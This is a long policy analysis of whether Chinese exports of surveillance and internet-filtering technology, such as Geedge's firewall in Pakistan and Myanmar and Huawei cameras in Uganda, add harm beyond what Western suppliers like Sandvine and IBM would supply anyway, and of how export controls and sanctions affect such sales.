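Non-Chinese suppliers of cameras and recognition software are easy to find. NEC and Idemia have performed about as well as Chinese developers in NIST's tests. Moscow has its own recognition system, Sfera, one of the six that Sania and colleagues studied. Companies outside China also build command centres. IBM agreed in 2012 to supply one to Davao City in the Philippines, the Duterte family's political base, according to a 2019 investigation by The Intercept. It is much harder to find a non-Chinese supplier that will equip a whole city on credit.

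China is a minor supplier of phone spyware. In a 2023 inventory for the Carnegie Endowment, Feldstein and Brian Kot counted at least 74 governments that had bought commercial spyware or phone extraction tools since 2011. Of these, 44 were autocracies, and 56 had bought from companies based in or connected to Israel. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are among the reported users of NSO Group's Pegasus.

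Phone extraction tools copy the contents of phones that police have seized. Cellebrite, also Israeli, is the best-known seller. Bahraini authorities used its software in prosecuting the dissident Mohammed al-Singace, and Russia was a customer until Cellebrite announced in 2021 that it would stop selling there. A government that loses access to Cellebrite can try MSAB of Sweden or Meiya Pico of China, so a Chinese company may fill the gap for this kind of tool.

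Data analysis software combines police records to show who is connected to whom. China itself is the best-documented autocratic buyer of Western software of this kind. According to the Associated Press's *Detailed findings from AP investigation*, IBM's agents sold its i2 analysis software to Chinese police throughout the 2010s, including in Xinjiang. One former agent, Landasoft, copied i2 and used it as the basis for a platform that tagged hundreds of thousands of people in Xinjiang as potential terrorists. IBM says it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of selling i2 to Xinjiang's public security bureau.

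Most exported internet filtering technology came from Western companies before Geedge existed. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found filters from the Canadian company Netsweeper in Pakistan in 2013 and in Bahrain, Sudan and Yemen in 2018. Another Canadian company, Sandvine, sold deep packet inspection equipment to governments including those of Egypt and Belarus, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists. The Russian company Protei also sells this equipment.

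| Tool | Main sellers outside China | Chinese sellers | Documented autocratic buyers | Likely result if Chinese sellers withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and recognition | NEC, Idemia, IBM | Huawei, Hikvision, Dahua | Uganda, Myanmar, Saudi Arabia | Replacement likely for governments that can pay upfront |
| Traffic filtering | Netsweeper, Protei; formerly Sandvine | Geedge, Huawei | Pakistan, Egypt, Belarus, Myanmar | Replacement possible, but harder since Sandvine's exit |
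| Phone spyware | NSO Group and other companies linked to Israel | Few known | Uganda, Saudi Arabia | Almost no change |
| Phone extraction | Cellebrite, MSAB | Meiya Pico | Bahrain, Russia | Little change |
| Data analysis | IBM, Palantir | Landasoft | China | Unclear, because few sales to other autocracies are public |

The table compares suppliers' willingness and capability, not their market share. No public source gives reliable market shares by value for any of these tools, partly because sellers and buyers keep prices secret.

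### Pakistan's firewall

Pakistan's national filter is the clearest case of one supplier replacing another. Amnesty International found Sandvine in trade records from as early as 2017 and traced its shipments to Inbox Technologies, SN Skies and A Hamson, three Pakistani companies that had worked for the government. The telecommunications regulator issued its first tender for the filter in 2018, and the version installed that year ran on Sandvine's technology. Sandvine was Canadian, but according to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, the San Francisco private equity firm Francisco Partners had bought it in 2017.

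Sandvine left Pakistan in 2023, amid what The Globe and Mail describes as growing scrutiny of its work there. The US government did not add Sandvine to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies, until February 2024. That date does not fit a summary by Lantern, which says that Sandvine left under US sanctions. Fear of sanctions may still have contributed to its departure.

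Geedge took over quickly because much of the old system was still there. Amnesty International found in the leaked files that an early version of Geedge's filter ran partly on Sandvine's equipment. Geedge also kept fibre-optic taps made by the American company Niagara Networks. A Hamson, one of the local companies that had received Sandvine's shipments, helped install and maintain the Chinese system. New servers came from ELINC China, part of a state-owned electronics group.

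Sandvine, now called AppLogic Networks, told The Globe and Mail that it was not aware of Geedge, and that any reused hardware was off-the-shelf equipment with no capability unique to Sandvine's product. This is plausible, and it helps explain why replacement was so easy. If the servers are ordinary, a departing supplier takes away little except its software and support. Niagara told Amnesty International that it often does not know who its end customers are.

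### Replacement in each direction

Sandvine's departure did not rid Pakistan of its filter, so a Chinese company can replace a Western one. The objection also depends on a Western company being able to replace a Chinese one. Pakistan's history supports this up to a point, since the government had obtained filters from two Canadian companies before it turned to Geedge, but by 2023 one of them, Sandvine, had just left. Without Geedge, the government might have kept the old equipment running unsupported, gone back to Netsweeper or approached Protei. Nobody has measured the difference between Geedge's filter and whichever of these Pakistan would have ended up with, and that difference is what the Chinese sale added.

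Egypt is a useful comparison because no Chinese successor to Sandvine has come to light there. In a letter to the campaign group Access Now, AppLogic Networks (2026) said that Sandvine had left its Egyptian government customers by 31 March 2025 and planned to leave the rest by the end of that year. It later announced that the exit was complete. Yet more than 630 websites were still blocked in February 2026, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ, partners urge AppLogic Networks to disclose details on Egypt withdrawal* (2026). One of its examples, the news site Zawia3, is weak evidence because Egypt blocked it in February 2025, before the exit.

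Egypt may not need a new supplier to continue blocking sites. AppLogic Networks says that neither it nor Sandvine "owns any hardware" in Egypt, but Egyptian customers could still own some. The Committee to Protect Journalists asked the company for a detailed report on any remaining hardware. Egypt's providers could also block sites by name or address with much simpler equipment. A government that already has a filter can apparently keep censoring after it loses its supplier, although it may find new VPNs harder to block without updates.

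Sandvine withdrew from many more countries than these two. When the US government took the company off its Entity List in October 2024, Sandvine had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving 24 more, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024). AppLogic Networks says over 20 of the remaining exits were complete by the end of 2025, which brings the total to more than 50 countries. By comparison, four foreign governments are known by name to have bought from Geedge. Many of Sandvine's customers were probably phone companies managing congestion rather than censors. Even so, a single Western company once had customers in more autocracies than Geedge is known to have had.

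The effect of such exits on *p* depends on how many sellers remain. Suppose that *n* companies outside China could supply an equivalent filter, and that each would agree to sell with probability *q*, independently of the others. Then

*p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With five such companies and *q* = 0.5, *p* is about 0.97, so a Chinese sale adds only about 3% of the harm. That share rises to about 6% if one company leaves, 50% if four leave, and 100% if all five leave. The formula favours the objection by assuming that the companies decide independently. Western companies face similar laws and pressure from the same campaigners, so they are likely to refuse the same customers, which makes *p* lower than the formula gives.

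Chinese sales therefore matter more when Western companies hold back. Twenty years ago, a Chinese filter would have been one of several options for most autocrats. As other suppliers withdraw, the case that Chinese exports are a distinct threat gets stronger, even if Geedge's product never improves.

### Western parts in Chinese systems

The line between Chinese and Western suppliers is also not always clear. Geedge uses Sentinel HASP, a licensing tool from a subsidiary of the French company Thales, to set time limits on its customers' access to its software, according to Global Voices. Geedge uses these limits to make sure that governments keep paying.

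Amnesty International and Thales disagree about how much Geedge depends on this tool. Amnesty says that Geedge's machines will not work without it. Thales confirmed that Geedge was a client but said that the software could run without its product, which had "nothing to do with the surveillance function", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investigation reveals that a Chinese company is allegedly exporting censorship technologies* (2025). A line from the leak, published by Lantern (2026), records that a licence in Pakistan expired on 21 October 2023 and that the system went on authenticating and providing service. This gives Thales some support because the installation kept working with an expired licence, but it does not show that Geedge could have removed the tool altogether.

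Other foreign contributions were more ordinary. Geedge sent installation packages to clients from a server in Germany, according to IJ4EU, a fund for cross-border journalism. The server was in a data centre owned by Alibaba, a Chinese company, so Germany contributed little more than the location. In Kazakhstan the hardware was Taiwanese. Hioe (2026) reports that InterSecLab traced 1,708 network appliances that ADLINK Technologies supplied to Geedge in 2019 and 2020. On the buyers' side, Frontiir, the Myanmar provider whose data centres held Geedge's equipment, had received investment from Denmark, Norway and Britain.

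American companies had a much larger role inside China. Kang (2025) concluded in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* that American companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance system. The Associated Press investigation drew on tens of thousands of leaked emails and confidential documents, procurement records and more than 100 interviews. In 2009, for example, IBM worked with a Chinese defence contractor, Huadi, on the second phase of the Golden Shield. The blueprint described databases to track hundreds of thousands of people online and listed "Consolidate Communist Party rule" as one aim. IBM called any such dealings "old, stale interactions" and said it had no knowledge of present abuse.

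Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to their cameras until the US imposed sanctions. Seagate and Western Digital make hard drives for the video systems that Chinese police use. The flow of American technology slowed considerably from 2019, and Chinese companies have since built on that technology and replaced some of it. Kang still found Nvidia and Intel chips critical to Chinese policing systems in 2025.

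Some of these contributions are better evidence than others about whether another supplier would fill the gap. A hard drive stores whatever the customer records, and neither its maker nor a chip maker could take over if Huawei dropped a contract in Kampala. IBM's analysis software and its work on the Golden Shield are stronger evidence, because they show that an American company was willing to design systems for political policing in an autocracy when the law allowed it or was unclear. That raises *p* for the 2000s and early 2010s. It is weaker evidence for today, since IBM has restricted such sales and several other companies have left.

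The parts give Western governments some influence over Chinese exports. If Chinese manufacturers cannot easily replace an American chip, cutting off the supply could make their systems worse or more expensive everywhere. Small components may give less influence, since the Thales dispute suggests that a company may be able to do without them.

### What the Chinese offer adds

Those who see Chinese technology as a distinct threat reply that rival suppliers do not offer the same thing. They point to Chinese suppliers' lower prices, state financing, complete systems, experience of repression at home and lack of human rights conditions.

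The evidence on price comes mainly from phone networks, where Huawei has charged up to 30% less than its competitors. The figures available for Pakistan's filters don't suggest that Geedge won on price. The news site Coda Story, which revealed the Sandvine contract in 2019, reported that the contract was worth $18.5 million. Media reports cited by Amnesty International suggest that the government set aside an initial five billion rupees, about $17.9 million, in November 2023 for a wider digital infrastructure initiative linked to the new firewall. The two sums may not cover the same things, and the second was only a first instalment.

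There is better evidence that Chinese financing would be hard to replace, though only for large camera and network projects. Loans from China's Exim Bank covered most of the planned cost in the Philippines, and a poor government may not find similar loans elsewhere. But Uganda financed its Huawei cameras through a British bank, and the money reported for Pakistan's firewall came from a domestic research fund. Credit probably matters little for spyware and extraction tools, which cost far less than a city's cameras.

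Complete installation is an advantage for governments without engineers. The Globe and Mail reports that providers used to buy off-the-shelf software and load a list of banned sites, whereas governments now pay a company to send a team to install the system. Rivals do this too. Pakistan's interception system combines software from the German company Utimaco with monitoring centres from Datafusion in the United Arab Emirates, and all the country's internet providers must install it. Datafusion grew out of a business that once belonged to Nokia Siemens Networks. The business has changed owners and address, but autocracies can still buy its product.

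For internet filtering, the best-supported reason to doubt that other suppliers would fill the gap is the experience Chinese firms gain at home. The Globe and Mail reports that Chinese technologists met in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, in July 2024 to discuss how to stop people bypassing the Great Firewall. According to Lantern's summary, Geedge intended to pass the features it developed for Xinjiang on to its foreign clients, and the company's documents list nine commercial VPNs as "resolved". No Western seller has a home market that demands constant work against VPNs. Protei may become a closer substitute because its home market, Russia, does demand such work.

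The advantage has limits even in filtering. According to Lantern, Psiphon gained users in Myanmar during the worst disruptions because commercial VPNs failed first. In facial recognition, domestic experience has not given Chinese companies a clear lead in accuracy over NEC or Idemia. There is also no public evidence that they have exported the most distinctive functions used in Xinjiang, such as alarms triggered by a person's ethnicity.

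Human rights conditions made little difference while Sandvine was supplying Pakistan, Egypt and Belarus, and Israeli export licences did not keep Pegasus from Saudi Arabia. Amnesty International says the German government has refused to answer parliamentary questions about export licences for Utimaco and Datafusion.

At least one filtering company has since tightened its conditions. AppLogic Networks now requires a separate licence for functions such as blocking and redirecting traffic, and says its pre-sale checks have led it to turn down some business. It does not trust such checks to work everywhere. According to AppLogic Networks, Sandvine said when it announced its withdrawal in 2024 that leaving countries without strong legal protections was the best way to prevent misuse. Geedge, by contrast, gave Myanmar's junta a list of apps to block.

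AppLogic Networks also says that no other networking vendor in the world has chosen to do business only in democracies. The company has an obvious interest in making this claim, but if it is true, an autocrat looking for filtering technology can still approach every other vendor, including the Western ones.

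## What control the Chinese government and companies keep

After the sale, a Chinese supplier may be able to access a system, receive its data or refuse to repair it. This influence could make the threat distinct even where other sellers offer the same equipment. It takes four forms, and evidence of one rarely shows that another exists.

| Form of influence | How it works | What would establish it |
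|---|---|---|
| Technical access | The supplier or the Chinese state can enter the system after the sale | Login records, or a way in that independent engineers can reproduce |
| Data flows | Copies of the buyer's data reach China | The data on a Chinese server, or records of the transfer |
| Dependence | The system gets worse without the supplier's updates, parts and engineers | Support contracts, and failures after a supplier leaves; for political leverage, a threat to withhold support |
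| Methods and standards | The buyer's police adopt Chinese practices or technical rules | A change in police practice after training, or a tender that requires a Chinese standard |

### Access to Geedge's systems

According to Global Voices, InterSecLab found in the leaked files that Geedge's foreign systems depend on employees in China to manage them remotely. Tong and Cai write that the company also updates the inspection software from China. Anyone who can replace the software on a national filter could also change what it records and where it sends the records.

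A government that asks for help and lets an engineer log in presumably knows that the engineer is there. This is different from a backdoor, which gives access without the client's knowledge. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, warns that Chinese-built infrastructure creates the potential for covert access, but adds that the Geedge documents do not show it happening.

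Access also seems to vary by country. Justice For Myanmar concluded from Geedge's diagrams that private fibre links connect Myanmar's filters to the command centres, and that this management network is "likely completely isolated from the internet". If so, an engineer in China could not log in over the internet. But Geedge sends engineers to Myanmar, and an engineer in the server room has at least as much access as one connecting remotely.

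Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall*, an opinion article, infers that Chinese party officials can obtain client data from Geedge because the company keeps parts of its system in China, where security laws are sweeping. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work, which is a good reason to doubt that Geedge could refuse a request, but it is not evidence that anyone has made one.

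Chinese intelligence can also get into foreign networks that China did not supply. The FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* describes hackers who target the large routers of telecommunications providers and often modify them to keep long-term access. Finding Chinese hackers in a client's network would therefore not prove that Chinese equipment let them in, since they might have got in just as easily if the government had bought from another supplier.

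### Data that may have reached China

InterSecLab also found that Geedge shared data about its clients' internet users with students at MESA Lab, the state research group that much of Geedge's staff came from. Sheffey and colleagues independently support part of this finding. The lists of site names that apparently came from taps on Ethiopia's network were in MESA Lab's code repositories. One has "Top200w" in its file name, which probably means the two million most visited names, since "w" is a common Chinese abbreviation for ten thousand. A similar list, apparently from Xinjiang, was stored alongside it.

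The files are strong evidence that data from a foreign network reached a Chinese state laboratory. Because a list of popular sites does not identify the people who visited them, the files are only weak evidence that the laboratory's students could see what individual Ethiopians did online.

Zimbabwe's deal with the facial recognition company CloudWalk included a transfer of data. The government signed the partnership in March 2018, and officials said they would first use the technology to preserve "law and order", according to Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China’s AI aspirations) threw a wrench* (2020). CloudWalk would build the infrastructure and get access to voters' face images in return, according to Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean’s face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking*. Quartz's *China is exporting facial recognition software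 to Africa, expanding its vast database* put the number of faces in the millions. The images would have commercial value because software trained mainly on Asian faces must also be trained on African faces to work well in Africa.

It is much less clear that CloudWalk ever received them. A few months after the deal, the company was still waiting for the database and was training its software on images it had collected itself, according to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*. The headline of the later Biometric Update article says that CloudWalk has the faces, but the text says only that the company is "getting nearer" to a database of all registered voters. A delivery record would settle the question. Without one, a sudden improvement in CloudWalk's accuracy on African faces that its rivals didn't match would be a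 hint that it had received the data.

The best-known allegation of data theft concerns the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and a Chinese state-owned company built. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that the building's computers had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. Biometric Update's *Chinese facial recognition partnerships with African governments concern pundits* describes a later account in which African Union officials accused China of the hacking.

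China's ambassador to the African Union called *Le Monde*'s report absurd. Moussa Faki Mahamat, chair of the African Union Commission, said the allegations were false, and Huawei, which had supplied equipment for the data centre, denied that its technology had leaked anything. Faki had a diplomatic reason to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, but *Le Monde* relied on anonymous sources. The allegation is plausible but unproven without network records from the building. Even if it is true, it concerns espionage against an international organisation, so it does not show that China collects footage from the police cameras it sells.

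### Updates and the cost of leaving

Geedge's software for Myanmar came with a free three-year warranty that included monthly updates and visits from technicians. Justice For Myanmar reports that Geedge expected the transport and communications ministry to buy more support once the warranty ended, with two of the company's engineers on site.

Updates can also bring functions tested in China to foreign police. Tong and Cai write that clients can "inherit" capabilities that Geedge first tested and refined in China. According to the Georgetown article, clients can also request features. InterSecLab argues that Chinese companies learn from each foreign installation.

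But clients don't always install the latest version. In February 2024 Kazakhstan was still running version 21.09, according to Lantern's index page *Kazakhstan*. Geedge numbers other releases by year and month, so this version probably dated from September 2021. A function that Geedge finished testing in Xinjiang in 2023 would not have reached Kazakhstan by February 2024 unless someone had added it separately.

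The same index shows how much Kazakhstan depended on the company. Geedge maintained separate Kazakh branches of several programs and a control console in Chinese and Russian. When Kazakhstan moved to a single time zone in 2024, Geedge's staff had to coordinate the change to its filtering system. Loginov reported in *Kazakhstan* that a Kazakh ministry has denied cooperating with Geedge, but the denial is hard to reconcile with these details.

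What would it cost a client to leave? Suppose that it keeps the filter but gets no more updates, and that a tenth of VPN servers move to a new address each month. After a year, its block list would cover

0.9^12 ≈ 28%

of the servers it once covered. The monthly rate is made up, but it shows how quickly this part of a filter can become useless. The blocking of news sites would last much longer, because a newspaper usually wants its readers to find it under the same name.

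Pakistan kept some of its servers and fibre taps when it changed suppliers, so switching can be fairly easy if a replacement is available. It is harder for a city with thousands of cameras. Face vectors from one company's software generally don't work with another's, so the new supplier has to process every stored photograph again, and the police have to learn a new control system. In Nepal, a template for government tenders requires cameras to support Hik-Connect, Hikvision's cloud service, according to Associated Press' *US tech enabled China's surveillance empire*. This favours Hikvision in later purchases. But Hik-Connect relies on Amazon Web Services, so an American company also has some control over it.

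Dependence would give Beijing political leverage only if Beijing could make a company withhold support and the client believed that it might. Tong and Cai found no explicit state directives in the Geedge leak. The best-documented case of political pressure leading a supplier to leave autocratic clients is that of a Western company, Sandvine. An autocrat worried about losing support might therefore regard a Chinese supplier as safer.

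### Police training and technical standards

China also trains foreign police. Xi Jinping proposed the Global Security Initiative, a broad programme of security cooperation, in 2022. In the initiative's 2023 concept paper, China offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. China's Ministry of Public Security promotes its training at an annual policing forum in the eastern city of Lianyungang. At the September 2024 forum, the minister, Wang Xiaohong, said China had trained 2,700 foreign officers in the past year and would train another 3,000 in the next.

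These figures show that China takes the effort seriously, but they don't show what the officers learned or whether they used it. A course on drug smuggling counts the same as one on finding protest organisers. To show that training spreads Chinese methods, researchers would need the course materials and evidence that police later changed their practices.

Technical standards could gradually give Chinese companies an advantage. In December 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for facial recognition and video monitoring at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency. The agency's standards are voluntary, but poorer countries often adopt them as policy. If a tender requires equipment that meets a standard, the companies that wrote the standard have a head start because their products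 probably comply already.

A standard can also make customers less dependent on a supplier. If every camera sends video in the same format, a city can replace its Hikvision cameras a few at a time and keep the same control room. A standard is more dangerous if it specifies functions such as recording ethnicity, since manufacturers may then build them into products for every customer. A proposed standard has neither effect on its own, so useful evidence would be an approved standard and a government contract that cites it.

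### The Tibetans in Nepal

Chinese technology helps Nepal's government watch people whom China itself regards as a threat, whereas most of the people Ugandan police look for are of no interest to Beijing. Thousands of Tibetans fled to Nepal after China crushed their uprising in 1959, and Kathmandu became a centre of the Free Tibet movement.

In 2012, Nepalese officials put nearly 20 cameras around the Boudhanath stupa, a Buddhist shrine in a Tibetan neighbourhood of Kathmandu. The officials said the cameras were for safety, but Tibetans feared that China controlled the cameras, according to *Nepal* (2012). Police added 35 night vision cameras after a monk set himself on fire there in 2013. In 2016, the Chinese company Uniview installed the cameras for the capital's first safe city project. Most of Kathmandu's cameras now send footage to screens in a police building near the Chinese embassy.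 A sign beneath the screens reads "With the compliments of the Ministry of Public Security of China".

Rupak Shrestha, a professor who has studied surveillance in Nepal, told the Associated Press that police there were also trained to use the new cameras, recognise possible symbols of the Free Tibet movement and anticipate dissent. Hundreds of Nepalese police have trained in China. This training is much better evidence that Chinese methods are spreading than the attendance figures from Lianyungang, because Nepal's police would have had little reason of their own to study Tibetan protest symbols.

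A gift of police radios to Nepal is rare evidence of what would have happened without China. In 2013 China donated a $5.5 million system from Hytera, a partly state-owned company. A retired Nepalese officer said that Nepal had first considered American equipment for use only in its two largest cities. China also wanted coverage near the Tibetan border, and Nepal agreed. The police installed the system in Sindhupalchowk, a district with a road that Tibetan refugees use. If the officer is right, Nepal would have had police radios anyway, and China mainly added coverage of the refugees' route.

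There is less evidence about how the cameras have affected individual Tibetans. Sonam Tashi, a former activist, said police pick up likely protesters before dates such as the Dalai Lama's birthday, and Nepal's police magazine confirmed in 2018 that the force was building a system to predict who would protest. But officers may already know the most active protesters by name, and the Associated Press does not trace any arrest to a camera match.

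The number of Tibetans who reach Nepal has fallen from thousands a year to single digits, according to Tibetan officials there, and Nepal's Tibetan population has dropped from over 20,000 to half that or less. Surveillance is only one possible cause. China has tightened its own border controls, and Tibetans without refugee cards cannot work legally or open a bank account in Nepal. *Tibetans depart Nepal, a former safe haven transformed under Chinese pressure* (Associated Press, 2025) reports that Tashi left for India after failing to get identity papers for his son. DW reports that Nepal's government has repeatedly said it does not allow "anti-China" political activity, and describes heavy diplomatic pressure from Beijing since 2008.

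China can benefit from this arrangement without access to the cameras, because Nepalese police can stop protests themselves. Some surveillance comes directly from China. Rapke Lama, who lives in Nepal, was arrested in April 2024 soon after he crossed the border to meet a friend who had invited him on WeChat. He believes that Chinese police had read their messages. If he is right, the police used a Chinese app and didn't need an exported police system.

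The Chinese foreign ministry called the claim that China works with Nepal to watch Tibetans "sheer fabrication driven by ulterior motives". The Nepalese government did not respond. A complete denial is difficult to believe, because the sign in the police building marks a gift from China's Ministry of Public Security. A post by the Chinese authorities in Tibet also describes a joint command with Nepal that meets several times a month to discuss border patrols and returning people who cross.

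### A political model or a business

The dispute over intent is whether Beijing wants other countries to copy its political controls or simply finds it useful when its companies sell them. According to Justice For Myanmar, Fang Binxing has said that Geedge was a response to the "go global" policy, which encourages Chinese companies to invest abroad. Tong and Cai write that official plans list digital infrastructure, data governance and network security as areas for cooperation with Belt and Road countries.

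Benson and Goldstein describe a chain of development in which the government sets broad aims for security, the Chinese Academy of Sciences trains people and builds the technology, and companies such as Geedge turn it into products. This is convincing evidence that the state helped create what Geedge sells, but weaker evidence that the state decides who buys it.

The commercial explanation fits other facts better. "Go global" applied to Chinese companies in general, and a founder who wants official support has reason to present his business as part of national policy. Gagliardone found that African governments chose many of their own communications projects. Geedge's clients choose what to block. Xi said in December 2017 that China would not export its model or ask other countries to copy its methods. Weiss argued in 2019 that Beijing mainly wants a world in which its own rule is safe, which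 does not require other countries to become like China.

Greitens takes a position between the two. She told the Associated Press that China has "a set of solutions that it's happy to share with the world" and is certainly exporting tools that matter to authoritarian rule. Both claims could be true without the Chinese government directing each sale.

The companies deny political aims. Huawei describes its products as "general-purpose". Dahua and Hikvision say they check for possible abuse, and Hikvision rejects any suggestion that it is complicit in repression. Geedge, China's foreign ministry and its internet regulator did not respond to questions from The Globe and Mail and its partners about the leak.

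The terms of a deal are better evidence than these statements. Uganda borrowed from a British bank to buy Huawei cameras, which looks like an ordinary sale. In Nepal, the Chinese state gave the equipment away and asked for coverage where Tibetans cross the border. This was clearly deliberate, but it was meant to protect the Chinese state's own rule, and China would have had the same reason to do it if Nepal had been a model democracy.

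## Export controls, sanctions and limits on use

Police can use a Chinese surveillance system against protesters only if the seller can get parts, the buyer can pay, and the buyer's own laws permit the system or go unenforced. Governments and campaigners have tried to intervene at each of these points and to help the people under surveillance. The table shows what their measures could do about one kind of sale, from a Chinese company to the government of a third country such as Uganda.

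| Point of action | Main measures | Status in late 2026 | Effect on a sale from China to Uganda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | US limits on advanced chips and on supplying listed companies | In force, with some chips released to approved buyers | Raises the seller's costs if it can't replace the part |
| Chinese sellers | US bans on investment, procurement and imports | In force | Reduces the seller's income elsewhere |
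| Western sellers | EU dual-use regulation, Wassenaar Arrangement, 2023 code of conduct | The EU regulation is binding; the other two depend on national law | None |
| Finance | Rival infrastructure funds; a proposed charge on surveillance AI | The funds exist; the charge is only an idea | Could win the contract for someone else |
| Buyers' laws | Disclosure, data protection, court orders, bans on live facial recognition | Varies by country | Could limit the use of any seller's system |
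| People targeted | Circumvention tools; AI companies' rules on surveillance | US funding cut back or disputed since 2025; rules in force | None, but may reduce the harm afterwards |

### Chips and other parts

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods abroad or supplies certain customers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most AI models. Nvidia designed slower chips for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, and the US restricted those in October 2023.

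Benson and Goldstein found signs of the shortage in the Geedge leak. Geedge's researchers were exploring how language models could combine people's locations, contacts and browsing into profiles that predict who might cause trouble. In files from 2024 they discussed "GPU limitations". They then relied more on knowledge graphs, an older method that stores facts and the links between them, and looked for ways to get more out of the A800s they already had.

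The timing of Geedge's chip shortage is consistent with export controls having caused it, but demand for chips was also surging in China, so Geedge might have run short anyway. The shortage affected research on prediction, while the filter that Geedge sold to Myanmar works mostly with fixed rules, which don't need advanced GPUs. Chip controls may therefore delay a product Geedge could export in a few years, but they are unlikely to weaken what it exports now.

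The US has since let approved Chinese customers buy some better chips, including Nvidia's H200. According to Benson and Goldstein, Chinese companies immediately placed large orders, which Beijing blocked to promote Chinese chips and gain leverage. Benson and Goldstein want stricter controls and argue that even a temporary delay gives democracies time to prepare. Their argument is reasonable if someone uses the time, for example to fix the weaknesses in circumvention tools.

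The controls may also have helped autocrats by giving Chinese developers, who had fewer chips, a strong reason to make efficient models. An autocrat who downloads one of these models needs fewer chips to run it. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats as part of Chinese developers' adjustment to the controls. DeepSeek would have wanted efficiency anyway, so it's hard to tell how much the controls contributed.

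Ordinary parts are even harder to control. A vocational school in Xinjiang still specified American processors in 2024. US rules name the region's police, but most of the surveillance contracts that C4ADS flagged there list other buyers. Kondi concludes that China's growing domestic industry limits the effect of sanctions on named manufacturers, and recommends also targeting distributors and end users. The biggest distributors are China's three state telecommunications companies, so serious sanctions on them would disrupt far more than surveillance.

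The Associated Press (2025) reported that, after its investigation, American lawmakers from across the political spectrum called on American companies to stop selling surveillance equipment to Chinese police. A ban would deal with the most direct sales, but a processor can pass through several distributors before it reaches a police station.

### The Entity List

Americans and foreign companies need a US licence to supply certain goods to organisations on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. In October 2019 the department added 28 Chinese organisations for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), 20 were police bodies and eight were companies, including Hikvision, Dahua, the facial recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and the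 phone extraction company Meiya Pico. The department presumes it will refuse a licence for most items. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that this was apparently the first time the US had used the list against companies over human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve American-controlled goods.

The list covers goods made in the United States and some foreign goods that contain American parts or technology. For most destinations, a foreign product is covered if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. An American company therefore needs a licence to sell Hikvision a processor, but Hikvision does not normally need American permission to sell the police in Kampala a camera made mainly from Chinese parts.

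The US also made the 2019 listings because of Xinjiang, not exports to other autocracies, so a company could end those exports and still belong on the list. Uniview installed cameras in Kathmandu, but the US added it in December 2024 for enabling high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs and the general population (Federal Register, 2024).

Tiandy is an exception, since the US listed it partly over its dealings with Iran, after a think tank report and pressure from Senator Marco Rubio, according to National Review's *U.S. Blacklists 35+ Chinese Tech Firms*. The US also uses the Entity List against suppliers from other countries. In December 2024 it added two Russian companies that had supplied facial recognition for use against peaceful protesters, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 8 Entities to the Entity List* (2024).

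The clearest success involved a Western company, Sandvine, which left dozens of non-democratic countries, reorganised its leadership and came off the US Entity List after eight months. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented this as proof that listing can change a company's behaviour. It probably can when the company depends on American suppliers and has enough customers in democracies to survive. However, the Chinese company Geedge had already replaced Sandvine in Pakistan.

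This suggests a counterpart to the formula for the harm that a Chinese sale adds. If *r* is the probability that another seller steps in after a Western company leaves, and *E* is the extra repression the system makes possible, the Western control prevents

(1 − *r*) × *E*.

In Pakistan, *r* was 1 or close to it. It may be lower in Egypt, where no Chinese successor is known. When *r* is high, Western controls do little for the people under surveillance, but they can still be worth having because a government may not want its own companies to take part in repression.

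A listed company could also buy through a subsidiary that was not on the list. In September 2025 the US extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later it suspended the new rule for a year, and China in return suspended export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion*. The suspension restored access to American goods for the subsidiaries of surveillance companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

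### Geedge and blocking sanctions

More than a year after the leak, no government appears to have sanctioned Geedge. Adding it to the Entity List would make some parts harder for the company to get, but its clients could still pay it.

A blocking sanction by the US Treasury goes further by freezing a company's assets in the United States and forbidding Americans to deal with it. Banks in other countries usually avoid the company too, because they need access to dollars. The Treasury can use this power to punish a Chinese company for a sale to a third country, as it did in November 2020 with CEIEC, the Chinese state-owned exporter. It accused CEIEC of helping Venezuela's government restrict the internet and monitor opponents, partly with what the Treasury described as a commercial version of the Great Firewall.

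A CEIEC account had changed Geedge's Kazakh system only a month before the sanction. Geedge's known projects in Ethiopia, Myanmar and Pakistan all came later, so the sanction did not keep the company out of foreign markets. The sanction may have pushed Geedge to deal with clients directly or through other exporters.

Blocking sanctions could matter more for large camera systems. Standard Chartered, which financed Uganda's Huawei cameras, does so much business in dollars that it would almost certainly have refused the loan if the US had blocked Huawei. But Huawei also maintains phone networks that millions of Africans use daily, and the same sanction would make it hard for the networks' operators to pay for repairs. A sanction limited to a small filtering company such as Geedge would do much less harm to bystanders.

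### Closing Western markets to Chinese companies

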